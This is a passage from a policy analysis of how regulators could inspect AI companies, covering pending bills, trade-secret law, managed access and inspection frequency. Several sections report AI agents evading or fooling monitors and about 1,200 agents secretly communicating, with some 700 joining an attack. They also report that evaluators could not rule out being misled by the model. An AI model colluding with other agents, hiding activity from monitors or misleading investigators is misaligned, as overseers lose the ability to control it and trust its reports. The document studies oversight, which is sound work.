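The developer would still choose the IVO, which resembles the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would partly offset this by giving the IVO a selfish reason to report problems. Under the bill's text, an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Access to records "at any time" comes close to a right of entry in practice, but it belongs to a private contractor, and the summary does not mention a right to enter premises.

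The bill's thresholds suit the largest AI companies better than developers of scientific AI. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" developer has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A "very large" one has revenues above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. A company with $40 million in revenue that sold a specialised virology model would need neither an auditor nor an IVO, even if its model were the most dangerous on the market.

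The Secure AI Act, which Senator Mark Warner unveiled in July 2026, covers models based on what they can do, so it could apply to that company. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model, including the weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The NSA could offer advice but could not block the release. This access would let the NSA test the model but not see who uses it, because an unreleased model has no customers yet.

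Neither bill is law. The FRONTIER Act went to committee on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending there. King & Spalding thought Warner's bills unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ends in early January 2027, when bills that have not passed lapse. If the FRONTIER Act did pass, it would stop states from imposing new auditing and verification duties, and its summary names the Illinois law as one of its targets.

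King & Spalding also report that leading AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and that the Treasury Secretary has discussed the idea with them. Brokers agree to let that body inspect their records as a condition of membership. A similar body for AI would avoid some of the constitutional questions because its inspectors would be private, but the industry would be inspecting itself.

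### What refusal would cost

The penalties for refusing access differ in both size and kind. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in about $13.7 million a day. The Secure AI Act's minimum fine of $100,000 a day would cost it 0.7% of its daily revenue, which it might choose to pay rather than hand over its weights, unless a court set the fine much higher. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day for each violation would cost it about 7%. In the EU, a company that kept inspectors out could face daily payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or about $685,000, plus a fine of up to 3% of its annual turnover, or $150 million. A reactor or pathogen laboratory that refuses inspectors can lose permission to operate, but none of the AI rules makes that the usual penalty.

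| Rule and status in December 2026 | Who may look | At what | Notice | Right to enter? | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors, in force | NRC staff | Records, premises, activities, nuclear materials | None needed | Yes, the plant | Breach of licence, which the NRC can suspend or revoke |
| US pathogen laboratories, in force | FSAP staff | Sites of regulated work and related records | None needed | Yes, the laboratory | Suspension or revocation; fines up to $500,000 per violation |
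| EU entry power for AI systems, in force | AI Office staff | Records, data, staff explanations | No minimum | **Yes**, but only premises in the EU | Fines up to 3% of annual turnover; daily payments up to 5% of daily turnover |
| EU Article 91, in force | AI Office staff | Documents and information about a model | A deadline in the request | **No**, documents only | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
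| EU Article 92, in force | AI Office staff or appointed experts | The model, including weights and hosting infrastructure | A deadline in the decision | **No**, model access only | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| US Executive Order 14409, in force | Federal testers | Models that companies offer | Up to 30 days before release | **No** | None |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted | An auditor the developer hires | Compliance with the law | Yearly audit | **No** right for officials | The developer breaks state law if it hires nobody |
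| FRONTIER Act, bill | A licensed IVO the developer retains | Unredacted records and assessments | "At any time" | **No** stated right; records only | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Secure AI Act, bill | NSA | The model, its weights and the software to run it | At least 21 days before release | **No**, model access only | At least $100,000 a day |

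## Can an operator use trade secrets to limit what a regulator sees?

A company that has to let inspectors in can still object that some of what they want to read is a trade secret. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An AI company has many, including its training methods, its filter settings and probably its customer list.

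American law mostly restricts regulators from passing on trade secrets, not from seeing them. A company can sue someone who steals a trade secret, but an inspector who reads it under a valid legal power has not stolen it. The limits on what inspectors may see come from particular inspection laws, so an AI law would contain them only if Congress wrote them in.

### What officials may pass on

The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose confidential business information that they learn at work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. It does not stop officials from reading that information. The section covers trade secrets, processes and a company's "style of work". Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and they lose their jobs.

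Section 1906 similarly protects bank customers. An examiner who reveals the names of a bank's borrowers without permission can also go to prison for a year. This would be a good model for scientific AI, because a biotechnology company using the AI may care more than the operator does about who learns what its chemists ask.

Section 1906 covers both public and private examiners, but section 1905 covers only federal employees and a few other groups, and would probably not cover the staff of private IVOs like those the FRONTIER Act proposes. A law that relied on private inspectors would need to extend the penalties to them. Private inspectors of medical devices must promise in writing to keep what they learn confidential from everyone but the government, but such a promise deters disclosure less than the threat of prison does.

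The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records, but its Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Many courts used to ask whether release would cause substantial competitive harm, a test the Supreme Court rejected in 2019 in a case about a newspaper's request for each grocery store's food-stamp takings. According to *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Department of Justice's summary of the ruling, information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Three justices would also have required companies to show genuine harm to their business, which would have excluded information that was only embarrassing.

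In an older case, General Electric tried to keep an internal report out of public view, and the court held that the nuclear law's protection for commercial secrets was not meant to hide information that is "merely embarrassing", according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *General Elec. Co. v. NRC*. Since 2019, a company has had a better chance of keeping such a report from the public if it normally keeps reports of that kind private. But a 2016 amendment allows agencies to withhold records only if they foresee harm from releasing them, which may restore part of the old test.

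FOIA applies only to records that the agency holds. If an inspector reads a document on the operator's screen and takes no copy, a journalist can request the inspector's notes but not the document.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding*, a company that wants the NRC to keep information from the public must mark the pages that contain it and give the reason next to it. A senior manager must also sign an affidavit describing the specific harm publication would cause. The NRC then considers whether the company has kept the information confidential, whether companies usually do so, and whether the information is already public.

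The NRC can publish even a genuine trade secret if the public's right to understand a licensing decision outweighs the harm to the company. It can also let contractors or officials from other agencies read the document under a protective agreement. The company can ask for a document back, but not if the NRC has relied on it in a decision or someone has requested it under FOIA. An affidavit is easy to provide when the secret is real, but a manager may hesitate to sign one for a claim the company can't justify.

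The pathogen programme's secrecy rules are mainly meant to prevent theft. Section 262a of title 42 of the U.S. Code keeps laboratories' security measures and their reports of thefts and releases out of FOIA responses. It also protects the parts of an inspection report that name a laboratory or its pathogens, if publishing them would endanger the public. But officials cannot use the section to withhold anything from Congress, and it lets them publish statistics. Much of what outsiders know about how well the programme works comes from GAO and HHS OIG, whose auditors had access to information withheld from the public.

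### When the government may have to pay

A company can also argue that the government has taken its property. Monsanto spent more than $23.6 million producing safety data that it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. Congress then let the EPA publish much of this data and use it when assessing competitors' products. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, which the government may not take without compensation.

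Whether Monsanto had a claim depended on when it had submitted the data. Before October 1972, the law did not guarantee secrecy, so Monsanto could not have relied on it. From then until September 1978, companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the law guaranteed their protection. If the EPA now broke that guarantee, Monsanto might be owed compensation, but even in that case it could not stop the EPA from using the data. After September 1978, the law specified what the EPA could publish, and the Court held that handing over data on those terms in return for a valuable registration "can hardly be called a taking".

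An AI licensing law should therefore specify, before the first company applies, what inspectors may see, whom they may tell and what the regulator may publish. A vague promise of confidentiality made to win the industry's support could become expensive.

The argument is weaker if companies get little in return. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to tell the state the ingredients of each brand, which officials could publish. So, as with consent to searches, the government would have a stronger legal position with a licence for restricted scientific answers than with a rule for every AI company.

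AI companies have started to make this argument too. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, claiming, among other things, that the law takes its trade secrets. The case concerns what a company must tell the public, so a victory for xAI would not show that a company could keep the same information from an inspector bound to secrecy.

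### What some inspectors may not see

Inspectors at a drug factory can examine records, files, processes and controls that bear on whether the drugs meet the law. But section 374 of title 21 of the U.S. Code puts several kinds of data out of their reach. They may not see prices, financial data, most sales data, most personnel data, or research data outside certain categories. The rules for premises that handle controlled drugs, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exclusion from inspection*, similarly exclude financial, pricing and most sales data unless the owner consents in writing. Food companies need not keep recipes among the records that one set of federal rules requires, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *What records are excluded from this subpart?*

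These exclusions do little harm in a drug factory, because an inspector can judge whether a tablet is pure without knowing what it costs, but the same wording would do much more harm in an AI law.

| Excluded data | What an AI inspector would lose |
|---|---|
| Sales | The billing records that show whether the log is complete |
| Personnel | The names of staff who can copy the weights, and when they left or changed jobs |
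| Research | Staff conversations with experimental versions of the model |
| Recipes | Training methods, which the inspector seldom needs |

If Congress copied the drug law's exclusions into an AI law, an operator could keep most of its records from inspectors even if all its trade secret claims failed. The drug law does have useful exceptions that let inspectors see shipment records and the qualifications of technical staff. In December 2022 Congress also confirmed that inspectors may examine the records of studies submitted to the government, including the electronic systems that hold them. An AI law could likewise exclude prices and salaries but expressly include the billing meter and the list of people with access.

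### What happened with chemicals

The best evidence of how companies use secrecy claims comes from the Toxic Substances Control Act. Under the act, companies must notify the EPA before they make a new chemical. GAO reported in 2005 that about 95% of these notices contained something marked confidential. The EPA could read the information but generally could not share it with state health officials or foreign governments.

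When Illinois regulators got access for a study, with the companies' cooperation, they found toxicity data that would have helped emergency planners. They also found companies that had apparently given the EPA information they should also have given the state.

The EPA suspected that many of the claims were unjustified but lacked the staff to contest them. It challenged about 14 a year, and the companies withdrew nearly all of those. The EPA had picked claims that looked weak, so the others were probably better on average. Even so, a company that marked too much as secret ran little risk. According to *Decades of Out of Control CBI*, an article from the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund, secrecy claims became more common as companies learned that making them had little or no consequence.

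Congress tightened the law in June 2016. The EPA must now decide within 90 days on claims that hide the identity of a chemical on the market, and on at least a quarter of most other claims. It published its first decisions three and a half years after the change, according to Denison, then a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund.

The EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* covers cases received up to April 2025.

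| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| All reviewed claims approved | 6,483 |
| All reviewed claims denied | 3,042 |
| Some approved and some denied | 1,168 |
| Closed without a decision, for example because the claim was exempt or withdrawn | 6,814 |
| Still under review | 17,364 |

The EPA rejected at least one claim in 39% of the cases it decided. This rate is better evidence of over-marking than the 14 challenges a year, because the EPA now has to review a representative share of claims. Its backlog was about as large as the number of cases it had closed in almost nine years, so clearing it at the same average pace would take nearly nine more. A 90-day deadline does little if the regulator has too few staff to meet it.

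The 2016 law also made most claims expire after ten years, and the first have now expired, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*. A company that wants to keep its information secret has to justify the claim again at least 30 days before it expires. Otherwise, the EPA may publish the information without further notice, as the law firm Wiley explains in *EPA Releases First List of CBI Claims Scheduled to Expire*. The expiries will affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027, according to Steptoe's *EPA prepares for TSCA CBI sunset amid industry concerns and litigation*.

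Expiry dates are a good idea because the company has to renew each claim it wants to keep. Companies will probably let many old claims lapse, so the EPA will not have to challenge each one. Ten years would be far too long for AI, where a filter setting may be obsolete within months. A claim could last one year unless the operator renewed it, with a longer period for training methods.

### How a secrecy claim gets in an inspector's way

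The chemical companies mostly limited what the EPA could share. An AI operator could also claim secrecy to obstruct the inspection itself, even if the claim would eventually fail.

Suppose an inspector asks on March 1 for an account's February conversations, and the operator replies that its lawyers must first check them for trade secrets. If the operator deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days and the lawyers take until March 31, there will be nothing left to hand over. The operator should have to preserve the requested conversations as soon as the inspector asks. If the operator objects to handing them over, it can seal a copy while a judge or a senior official decides, and the law should set a deadline for that decision.

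An operator can also agree to an inspection but keep it narrow. In the summer of 2026, METR and another evaluation group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, according to Charnock and colleagues. An operator could impose similar limits by calling the model and the infrastructure trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get any further information they ask for unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. The rule should be stricter for a government inspector, allowing the operator to ask for protective measures but not to refuse the request.

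Redaction causes a different problem, because the regulator may see everything while the public cannot tell whether it acted on what it saw. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, pointed out that the EU's draft rules on evaluating AI models included detailed protections for providers' business secrets but did not require the Commission to publish any results. He recommended publishing summaries with genuine trade secrets removed.

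Someone outside the regulator should still be able to read the full version. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving complete audit reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, while the public gets a shorter one. For a government inspectorate, the obvious readers are auditors who work for the legislature. *Disclosure of Information Potentially Containing Confidential Business Information* shows that the EPA already shares confidential chemical data with GAO after notifying the affected companies.

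Secrecy could also stop regulators from sharing what they learn. If someone splits a weapons project between two operators, an inspector who finds half of it at one may need to warn the other. The Trade Secrets Act allows disclosures that the law authorises, so an AI statute should explicitly authorise such warnings.

### Two weapons treaties

Concern for company secrets also helped stop an entire inspection system. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but does not provide for inspectors. From 1995 to 2001, its members negotiated a protocol that would have added them. Under the final draft, countries would have declared certain laboratories and vaccine plants, and inspectors would have visited some of them. A country that suspected another of cheating could have asked for an investigation.

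The American drug industry had opposed routine visits, partly because a sample from a fermentation tank could reveal a valuable strain. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would endanger national security and confidential business information. The talks collapsed, and the negotiators never finished the protocol.

It is hard to tell how much the business argument counted, since the United States gave it alongside two others. The doubt about catching cheats was serious, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. But the industry's opposition left the protocol with few powerful supporters in Washington.

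The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1993, raised the same worry about trade secrets. Its negotiators developed managed access, a set of arrangements that let inspectors verify a fact without seeing unrelated secrets. Chemical companies took part in the preparations, including trial inspections at their plants, and the American industry supported the treaty.

Under the treaty's verification annex, a country that faces a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may have inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. In exceptional cases, it may admit only some members of the team to part of a site. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals covered by the treaty or their breakdown products, so that a company's other chemicals stay secret.

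If the host keeps something covered, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the item has nothing to do with the suspected violation. This puts the burden on the host, which knows what the item is.

It is unclear how well managed access would work against a determined cheat. Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants, but no country has ever used its right to demand a challenge inspection, as Scher notes. The annex allows up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their access to the site. That delay would be too long at an AI operator, which could switch a filter back on in minutes.

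Secrets were probably easier to protect under the chemical treaty, because inspectors can often test a sample for a yes-or-no answer, such as whether it contains sarin. A microbe is harder to judge that way, because the details that make it valuable may also show whether it is dangerous. An AI inspection would involve both kinds of check. Confirming that a user has an approval reveals little else, but judging a conversation requires reading it.

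### Matching the protection to the secret

An inspector doesn't need to see most of an AI company's most valuable secrets. The model weights may have cost billions of dollars to produce, but the inspector needs only the file's hash to check which version is running. The inspector needs to read far more of the user files and logs, which would be less useful to a rival developer.

| What the inspector wants | Who would gain most from a leak | How much the inspector needs to see | Suitable protection |
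|---|---|---|---|
| User files | Rivals looking for customers; identity thieves | The full list and a sample of complete files | Read-only access on the operator's devices |
| Logs | The users' competitors | All the metadata and a sample of the text | Read-only access, with a record of every conversation opened |
| Safeguard settings | People trying to get round the filters | The settings and their history | A review room without phones; notes screened before they leave |
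| Training methods | Rival developers | Usually nothing; sometimes one specific fact | An automated check, or one or two named inspectors with a cooling-off period |
| Weights | Rivals, criminals and hostile states | The hash and the list of people with access | The operator's engineer calculates the hash while the inspector watches |

Courts and regulators in other fields have used most of these protections for years. Charnock and colleagues describe how, in patent cases in northern California, one company's experts read another's source code on the owner's secured computers at its lawyers' offices. The experts cannot remove copies, and every inspection is logged. It is difficult to argue that a government inspector should be denied access that a competitor's hired expert can get under these conditions.

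Banking inspectors from the European Central Bank also work in lockable rooms and get read-only access to the relevant systems. This prevents inspectors from breaking anything and the operator from later blaming them for a missing record.

Making inspectors use the operator's laptops makes it harder for them to copy files, but it lets the operator see what they are looking at. An operator that saw an inspector open one customer's file could alter related records before the next day. The EU rules deal with a similar problem by letting the Commission have logging switched off. A sealed record of what the inspector viewed would be better, because the operator could open it after the inspection and check that the inspector had not looked at anything they shouldn't have.

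Letting the operator screen an inspector's notes is riskier. A lawyer who can remove a filter's exact threshold, which is a legitimate secret, could also remove the sentence recording that the filter was off. The operator should have only a day or two to object, and only to the release of specific secrets, while the regulator keeps a sealed copy of the original notes. The inspector could also write the finding separately from the technical details, so that the finding could leave the building that evening.

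Automated checks can best protect secrets when the question is simple. A program could compare 10,000 live accounts with the approvals and report that 9,988 match and 12 do not, without showing the inspector any names. The inspector would then open only the 12 files. Scher describes a more ambitious version, where an AI reads a company's code and reports only whether it breaks the rules. He points out that inspectors would need to know that the right check had run every time and that nobody had tricked the AI.

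Inspectors can partly test such a program by planting violations for it to find. A program that misses one violation in ten has only about a 4% chance of catching all 30 planted ones. But the test works only if the operator cannot recognise the planted violations and real violations resemble them. Inspectors should therefore keep the right to open the underlying records, and should use it on a few randomly chosen records that the program passed.

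Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. This might help with a long technical document about training, but it seems less suitable for conversations, because the summary could leave out the one unusual question that mattered and the inspector would have no way of knowing.

### Would leaks help rivals or attackers?

The companies' concern is reasonable. An inspector at an AI company might overhear a conversation about an unreleased model or learn how the company's engineers solve a difficult problem, and cannot forget it. Charnock and colleagues count exposure of such know-how among the main risks of letting evaluators work on site, along with employees saying more in casual conversation than they would in writing.

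But the companies already take a larger risk with their own staff. California law makes most non-compete agreements void, so an engineer can usually move straight from one San Francisco laboratory to another. A cooling-off period would stop an inspector from doing the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest that an evaluator under strong enough restrictions could pose less of this risk than an employee. Congress would probably have to write the restriction into law for private inspectors, because a clause in their contracts might not be enforceable in California.

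Inspectors pose one risk that employees don't, because the same person may visit several rivals. The regulator could assign a separate team to each company, but that would cost more and keep inspectors from comparing companies. Someone who has seen how three companies protect their model weights is more likely to notice that a fourth does it badly. It might be better to let inspectors compare safeguards across companies but show training methods only to those who cover a single company.

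The IAEA lets countries reject individual inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets. An AI operator should be able to object to an inspector who recently worked for a competitor. But the regulator should decide, because an operator with a veto could also reject inspectors known to be thorough.

Attackers are a more serious concern than rivals. If inspectors log in remotely, anyone who steals their credentials may get the same access. Charnock and colleagues warn that an attacker with deep enough access could copy the model's weights, remove safety controls or insert a hidden weakness, and that leaked keys can stay valid for months. This risk is a good reason to keep the most sensitive checks on the operator's premises, but it doesn't justify avoiding inspection.

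Secrets can also be stolen from government computers. In 2015 the federal personnel office disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. If a regulator copied every operator's user files and filter settings, a single breach could expose the whole industry's secrets. Inspectors should therefore usually leave the records where they are and take only hashes, counts and the documents that support a finding. They need some copies because the operator could otherwise later dispute what they saw.

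Published findings can help attackers. If a report said that a filter fails when users write in a particular language, attackers would know what to try. The regulator could announce at once that it had found a serious weakness, then publish the details when the operator had fixed it or a set deadline had passed, whichever came first, so that a slow repair could not keep them secret indefinitely.

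Companies also worry that an inspector's notes will end up in a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. They conclude that developers will mostly have to accept the risk that bad findings will come out, since the purpose of an assessment is to find problems. The law should not protect the fact that a filter was off, though it can keep the filter's exact settings out of a court's public file.

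## Should inspectors be stationed at an AI operator, visit it, or watch remotely?

An inspector could be stationed permanently at an AI operator, as at a reactor; visit it, as at a pathogen laboratory; or read its records remotely. In 2026, AI companies let private evaluators try versions of all three. These evaluators had no legal powers and mostly studied the companies' own AI agents rather than their customers, but their experience shows what outsiders can learn inside an AI company and what obstacles they face.

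### What outsiders learned in 2026

The lightest version was a review of four companies in February and March by METR, which tests AI systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire about what their models could do, how their own staff used them and how they monitored that use. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluators saw more non-public information and had more editorial independence than in earlier reviews of this kind. But evaluators can learn from a questionnaire only what the people filling it in already know.

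METR employee David Rein went to Anthropic in March and worked on site for three weeks, where he could look for problems that nobody there had noticed. He had substantial access to some of the company's monitoring and security systems and to the staff who ran them. METR (2026) reported that he found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had already fixed, and that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on sabotage by its models. Broadly, some of the AI agents' activity could escape the monitors, and some monitors were easy to fool. Charnock and colleagues note that METR thought one flaw would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is fairly good evidence that on-site inspection finds problems a questionnaire misses.

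The exercise was still small, with one person examining part of one company's systems. The published account doesn't mention any check of whether staff acted on the alarms. According to METR, Anthropic received the full 26-page report, while only some of Rein's colleagues received a redacted version. More detailed findings followed in May. An Anthropic employee had suggested the exercise, so it reveals little about how a reluctant company would behave.

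The next visit came after the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

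The extra days gave the evaluators much better evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had compiled by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, OpenAI added 1,196 more, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the shared message board. The evaluators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. If they had left after two days, they would have relied on a much smaller set that the company had selected.

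OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It chose the period the evaluators could study, and the agreed questions left out its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The evaluators could ask for data but not extract it themselves. They could not query the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the scope and terms of the work, but the evaluators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text.

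The evaluators struggled with the amount of material, as any inspector would. The message board had about 1.2 million entries, and many transcripts were far too long for a person to read. The evaluators therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the evaluators could not rule out that it had misled them. A government inspectorate would need its own computing budget, and should preferably analyse a company's records with a model the company did not make.

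### What the chief executives promised

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside review team and giving it continuing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators access like that of employees.

Anthropic began hosting outside evaluators on October 15. A team from the evaluator METR now has employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture, a consulting firm. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six people, with company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require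 them to redact some sensitive findings. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It worried many people in the field and led to calls for new regulation, so Anthropic has at least allowed uncomfortable conclusions to be published.

On November 16, OpenAI announced a narrower pilot with four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will start with OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and Goodfire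 will mainly help OpenAI's researchers analyse what happens inside their models.

Critics say this is far less than employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge.

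That judgement seems fair for now, though the pilot is only three weeks old. Anthropic's arrangement is closer to what its chief executive promised, but most of what outsiders know about its terms comes from the company. OpenAI's four assessments also deal with how its models behave. None covers which customers get restricted answers or what those customers ask, which an inspector at a scientific AI operator would mainly want to know.

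### Does the inspector need a desk?

A reactor inspector has to be at the plant to check physical equipment such as valves. Most of what an inspector needs from a scientific AI operator is on servers, and someone with the right permissions could read it remotely. Banks are a closer comparison than reactors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps staff at the largest American banks, while British regulators mostly don't, but both monitor their biggest banks all year.

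Where inspectors work probably matters less than whether the same few people follow one company continuously and can ask it for anything relevant. They learn what is normal there, so they are more likely to notice a change. A company that files the same report every year can learn to make it reassuring, but it can't prepare for every question an inspector might ask. An AI operator's filters and customers may also change many times between annual visits, and an inspector who has followed those changes needs less time to catch up.

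Inspectors stationed on site can still miss problems. At Davis-Besse, two resident inspectors saw the evidence of the leak and did not recognise it. But Charnock and colleagues expect on-site evaluators to get quicker answers, understand more of the context and access sensitive systems more safely than they could over the internet. They recommend continuous on-site assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. If there aren't enough evaluators, they would accept repeated reviews that last until the work is finished, plus extra ones after serious incidents or major changes.

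Their main concern is AI agents that act inside the company, and evaluators may have to test those agents on live systems. A scientific AI operator's model only answers questions, so the case for stationing inspectors there permanently is weaker. Many of the checks would work at least as well remotely.

| What the inspector wants to know | Best place to check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do the log and the billing meter agree? | Remotely, every day | Software can compare the counts without reading any conversations |
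| Is the filter on for ordinary customers? | Remotely, at random times | The inspector can send test questions from a customer account |
| Is it on for staff and contractors? | On site | Some routes to the model may exist only on the company's network |
| Do reviewers really read the flags? | On site, without notice | The inspector can sit beside a reviewer and watch |
| Who can copy the model's weights? | On site | Remote access would give attackers another way in |
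| What are the staff worried about? | On site, regularly | People usually say more to someone they know |

Remote checks rely mostly on data the operator supplies, so the inspector sometimes needs to visit the site to find out whether the data match what the company is doing.

Surprise visits are difficult at an AI company. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators may need background checks, company laptops and supervision before they can start. This is much less of a problem if the same inspectors keep coming back, because the regulator could arrange their clearances and equipment when it grants the licence. The inspectors could then arrive unannounced on any working day.

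### How often would a visit catch a lapse?

Suppose an operator's biology filter stops working for some accounts and nobody notices for 30 days. If an inspector visits once, on a random day of the year, the chance that the visit falls within the lapse is 30/365, or about 8%. With *n* independent random visits, the chance that at least one falls within it is 1 − (1 − 30/365)^*n*, which is about 29% for four visits.

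| Length of lapse | 1 visit a year | 4 visits | 12 visits | 52 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 13% |
| 30 days | 8% | 29% | 64% | 99% |
| 180 days | 49% | 93% | Almost certain | Almost certain |

Spacing the four visits evenly would raise the chance of catching an accidental lapse from 29% to 33%, but a dishonest operator could then guess when it was safe to switch the filter off. The table also assumes that the inspector checks the right thing. Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests were off for exchanges with contractors for 11 months. A single random visit in that year would have had about a 92% chance of falling in those months, but an inspector who tested only customers' accounts would have found nothing wrong.

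A resident inspector would also miss some lapses, for the same reason. Suppose the resident has 60 different checks to make and does one each working day, so that each check is repeated every 60 working days. A 30-day lapse spans about 21 working days, so the chance of catching it is 21/60, or 35%. That is only slightly better than four full visits, although a resident might also hear about the lapse in conversation with staff.

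These figures are for lapses that leave no trace. If the operator keeps a dated history of its settings that it cannot secretly alter, an inspector who comes once a year can review all 12 months. The 8% then rises to nearly 100% for any lapse the history records. A daily test question sent from outside would also catch many lapses within a day or so. For an operator with few inspectors, good records and automatic tests help more than going from one visit a year to four. Extra visits help most with what the records leave out, such as a reviewer who closes flags without reading them.

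### Two inspectors or twenty?

The number of inspectors depends on which industry the regulator copies. The NRC stations at least two residents at each reactor site, so five AI operators would need about 10. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned a team of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. On that pattern, five operators would need 75 to 100.

| Pattern | Staff for each operator | Staff for 5 operators | Staff for 50 operators |
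|---|---|---|---|
| NRC residents | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| METR at Anthropic or Apollo at OpenAI | 6 | 30 | 300 |
| Federal Reserve, 2014 | 15 to 20 | 75 to 100 | 750 to 1,000 |

The NRC figure is too low to copy because it leaves out the regional specialists who support the residents. The Federal Reserve figure is probably too high for a company whose product only answers scientific questions, since a large bank has many businesses that can each fail in their own way.

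A rough estimate of the work puts the number of inspectors needed near the lower end. If inspectors read 300 user files a quarter at half an hour each, that takes 600 hours a year. Following up 200 flags a month at 15 minutes each takes another 600. Two inspectors have perhaps 3,400 working hours a year, which leaves 2,200 for matching logs, visiting customers, talking to staff and writing reports. So two people could probably keep up with the routine work at one operator, but they are unlikely to know enough virology, chemistry and computer security to judge everything they read. Ten dedicated inspectors and a shared group of ten or fifteen specialists might be enough for five operators.

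The right-hand column matters if the regulator licenses many small companies. Stationing two inspectors at each of 50 operators would take 100 people, about two-thirds of the number of resident inspectors the NRC had in 2022. Such a regulator would do better to copy the pathogen programme by scoring operators for risk, watching all of them remotely and visiting the riskiest most often.

Finding even 25 suitable people could be difficult. Leicht, who writes on AI policy, thinks METR comes closest to being able to do the whole job, with Apollo approaching that point and a few others doing parts of it. AI companies can also pay their staff far more than a government usually can. Any evaluator stationed at a company stops doing other work, such as testing new models before release, so if a government promised to inspect every operator continuously from next year, the inspections would probably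 be superficial.

### Who should send them?

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes giving the job to public officials with powers like those of bank supervisors. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a very large model, unless the developer accepted supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, observe meetings and question employees at any level. They could also decide how to respond to what they found, from giving informal advice to delaying a product or, in extreme cases, revoking a licence.

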